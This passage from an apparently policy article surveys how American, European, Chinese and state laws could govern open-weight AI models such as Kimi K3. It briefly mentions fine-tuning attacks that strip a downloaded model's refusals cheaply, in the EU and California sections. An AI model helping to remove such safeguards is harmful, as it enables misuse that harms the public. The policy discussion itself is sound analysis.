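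After publication, the order would probably be too late both legally and practically. American export regulations generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. The Biden administration kept this exclusion in January 2025, when it wrote a control for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration never enforced that control, and the November rule on remote computing removes it.

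The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion, as it already has for some encryption software and for files for 3D-printing guns. Doing the same for weights would mean checking who downloads each model. According to another article in Just Security, this would destroy "the core of open access" and do little about misuse in the United States.

Requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts might treat weights differently, since nobody can read them. If they treated weights as speech, the government would need very strong evidence of imminent harm to block publication, and it would have to give developers clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a judge.

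Moonshot doesn't export anything from the United States when it publishes weights in China, so an American export control of this kind can't stop the release. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of published models, but only at the right chokepoints. For Moonshot, the obvious chokepoint is its supply of chips.

### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act can apply to a Chinese or American developer that makes a model available in Europe. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model.

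The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines interpret this exemption narrowly. A licence doesn't qualify if it requires some commercial users to negotiate separate terms or restricts companies above a certain size. GLM-5.3's MIT licence should therefore qualify, but Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Chinese models took about twice that many. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks it finds, report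 serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The presumption also covers older open models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. However, developers have until August 2027 to make models of that age comply with the Act. Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these duties, but Meta refused.

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. By early December, it did not appear to have announced a penalty against an open-weight developer or ordered one to withdraw a model. Moonshot has a reason to comply if it wants European customers, but a developer with no business in Europe could ignore a fine, and its weights would remain available elsewhere.

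The Act does little about people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 of the original model's computing.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and has no exemption for open weights. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

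Publishing weights counts as releasing a model under SB 53. A developer therefore has to publish its risk assessment by the day the weights come out, but it can release the model even if the assessment is alarming. It may struggle to meet its duty to report incidents, since it can't see what people do with their copies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same computing threshold, and it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state has a general exemption for published weights.

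According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, so neither law would have covered Kimi K3 even if Moonshot had been an American company. California counts later fine-tuning by the same developer toward the threshold, but a person is a frontier developer only if they have used or plan to use that much computing themselves. Someone who removes a downloaded model's refusals on a rented server uses far less.

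Congress may change or override these laws. Lau and colleagues report that in November Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would replace only less strict state laws. The bill would then set a national minimum, and states could still demand more of open developers.

### China's registration duty and draft controls

Chinese officials have more direct power over the release of Chinese models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in a July speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source but also warned about AI's risks. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. Those rules do not cover the use of published weights abroad.

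On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Exporters would need a licence to transfer a large model's weights, source code or architecture abroad if any of these conditions applied:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

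Kimi K3 meets the second condition. ChinaTalk counts three other Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, two of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Developers could avoid this condition by making a model slightly smaller, but the ranking condition might still cover the smaller model. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

China's proposed export controls would exempt technology that is already public, and new open-source releases could receive automatic licences. The commerce ministry has said that exporters could go ahead once they register, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But in Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says it is unclear what this would mean in practice.

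The draft would offer automatic licences only for restricted technologies and would ban exports of some others outright. The banned technologies include tools that meet set technical thresholds and generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure. But according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the exemption for technology already in the public domain applies to banned categories too. A developer might therefore break the law by publishing such a tool, but anyone could legally pass it on afterwards. ChinaTalk thinks the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

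China's expanded export controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a state-affiliated account's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the duty has not stopped large open releases, though it may give officials advance notice of them.

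Even so, developers have become more cautious. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking abilities before release, Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. They link these choices to the proposed controls. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, because customers who can't download the model have to pay for access.

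### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Even after a developer publishes weights in China, American officials can still act against American companies that distribute or run them. MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous models could work because most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a large company's cloud. He compares such a ban to gun control, which can reduce harm even though some criminals keep their guns.

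The comparison holds for casual users, but sites outside the United States can keep offering the files. Controls on cloud companies may work better for the largest models, because few people own a server that can run Kimi K3, but they would do very little to restrict a model that runs on a laptop.

The Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models under an existing programme. Just Security cites two precedents. In 2024 the department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it banned a whole category of technology for internet-connected cars from Chinese and Russian suppliers. The first approach would let the department ban models from a particular developer, such as Moonshot. The second would let it use test results to decide which Chinese models to restrict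 and for what purposes.

The administration has also considered a less severe rule. According to Axios, a possible executive order in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. No company can honestly guarantee that a large model is secure, so many hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models anyway.

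### Business users

A government can set rules for its own suppliers without banning a model for everyone. Just Security suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write a voluntary testing standard for models, which federal agencies could later require in their contracts. An earlier standard for protecting sensitive government information became binding on defence contractors this way. A power company or a bank would have to show that its model had passed, wherever the developer was based.

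Officials can enforce rules like these because established businesses keep records and have contracts to lose. The disclosure plan that the administration has discussed for users of Chinese models depends on the same records and contracts, and neither it nor the other rules would stop an attacker.

A wider ban would have to define what makes a model Chinese. In *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Cursor's Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Moonshot's base model, could be hard to classify. Exempting such products would make the ban easy to avoid, but covering them would require companies to trace the origins of every model they used.

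In Europe, duties can fall on the business that uses a model as well as on its developer. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that builds a system for screening job applicants can't avoid them by choosing an open model. Regulators can check that system even if the model's developer is in China and doesn't respond to them.

### The person who misuses a copy

Breaking into a computer is a crime whether the intruder uses a closed model, an open one or none. The Atlantic Council would focus on such crimes and "regulate conduct, not code". This approach avoids burdening hospitals and universities that use the same model lawfully, and it works regardless of where the weights came from.

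But police can usually act only after an attack, and only if they can identify the attacker, which is harder when the attacker used a downloaded model. Many attackers also live in countries that won't extradite them. Prosecution is a reasonable response to fraud that victims can recover from, but a poor one to an engineered virus.

Lawmakers can sometimes outlaw a tool as well as its use. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. The police could charge someone for keeping such a model on a private computer, even if they found no image made with it. Such a ban works because the tool has hardly any lawful use, whereas a general model that can find software flaws is useful to defenders too.

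### Testing with or without China

Amodei wants mandatory tests to be global, and MacCarthy agrees that any solution has to include China. MacCarthy proposes that the United States require every model, open or closed, to pass safety testing before it can enter the US market, which would give Beijing a reason to cooperate. He thinks the two countries can reach an agreement if talks stay narrow and technical, and notes that they already work together against online scam centres. China's commerce ministry has said it worries that "non-state actors" could acquire malicious AI tools, which suggests that the two countries share an interest.

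A Just Security article argues that the United States and its allies can test Chinese models without China's help. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held back the results for months. The article, written by the official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time, blames indecision by the department's leaders. Ten governments already share testing methods through an international network, and the article recommends that close partners also run regular joint assessments.

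Each answer is right about a different purpose of testing. Allied governments can use test results to warn users, give defenders a list of weaknesses to repair and collect evidence for restrictions on hosts. For hacking, at least, a report is still useful for all of these a week after the model is published. But the allies can't make a Chinese developer withhold a dangerous model. Testing without China would therefore offer little protection in biology, where repairs could take years.

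Beijing could use China's registration duty to require a test before a model is published, though exporters currently have to declare only details such as the recipient and intended use. If such tests began, the United States wouldn't have to rely entirely on Beijing's word, because CAISI could run the same tests on the published weights and check the reported results. By then, however, it would be too late to stop the release.
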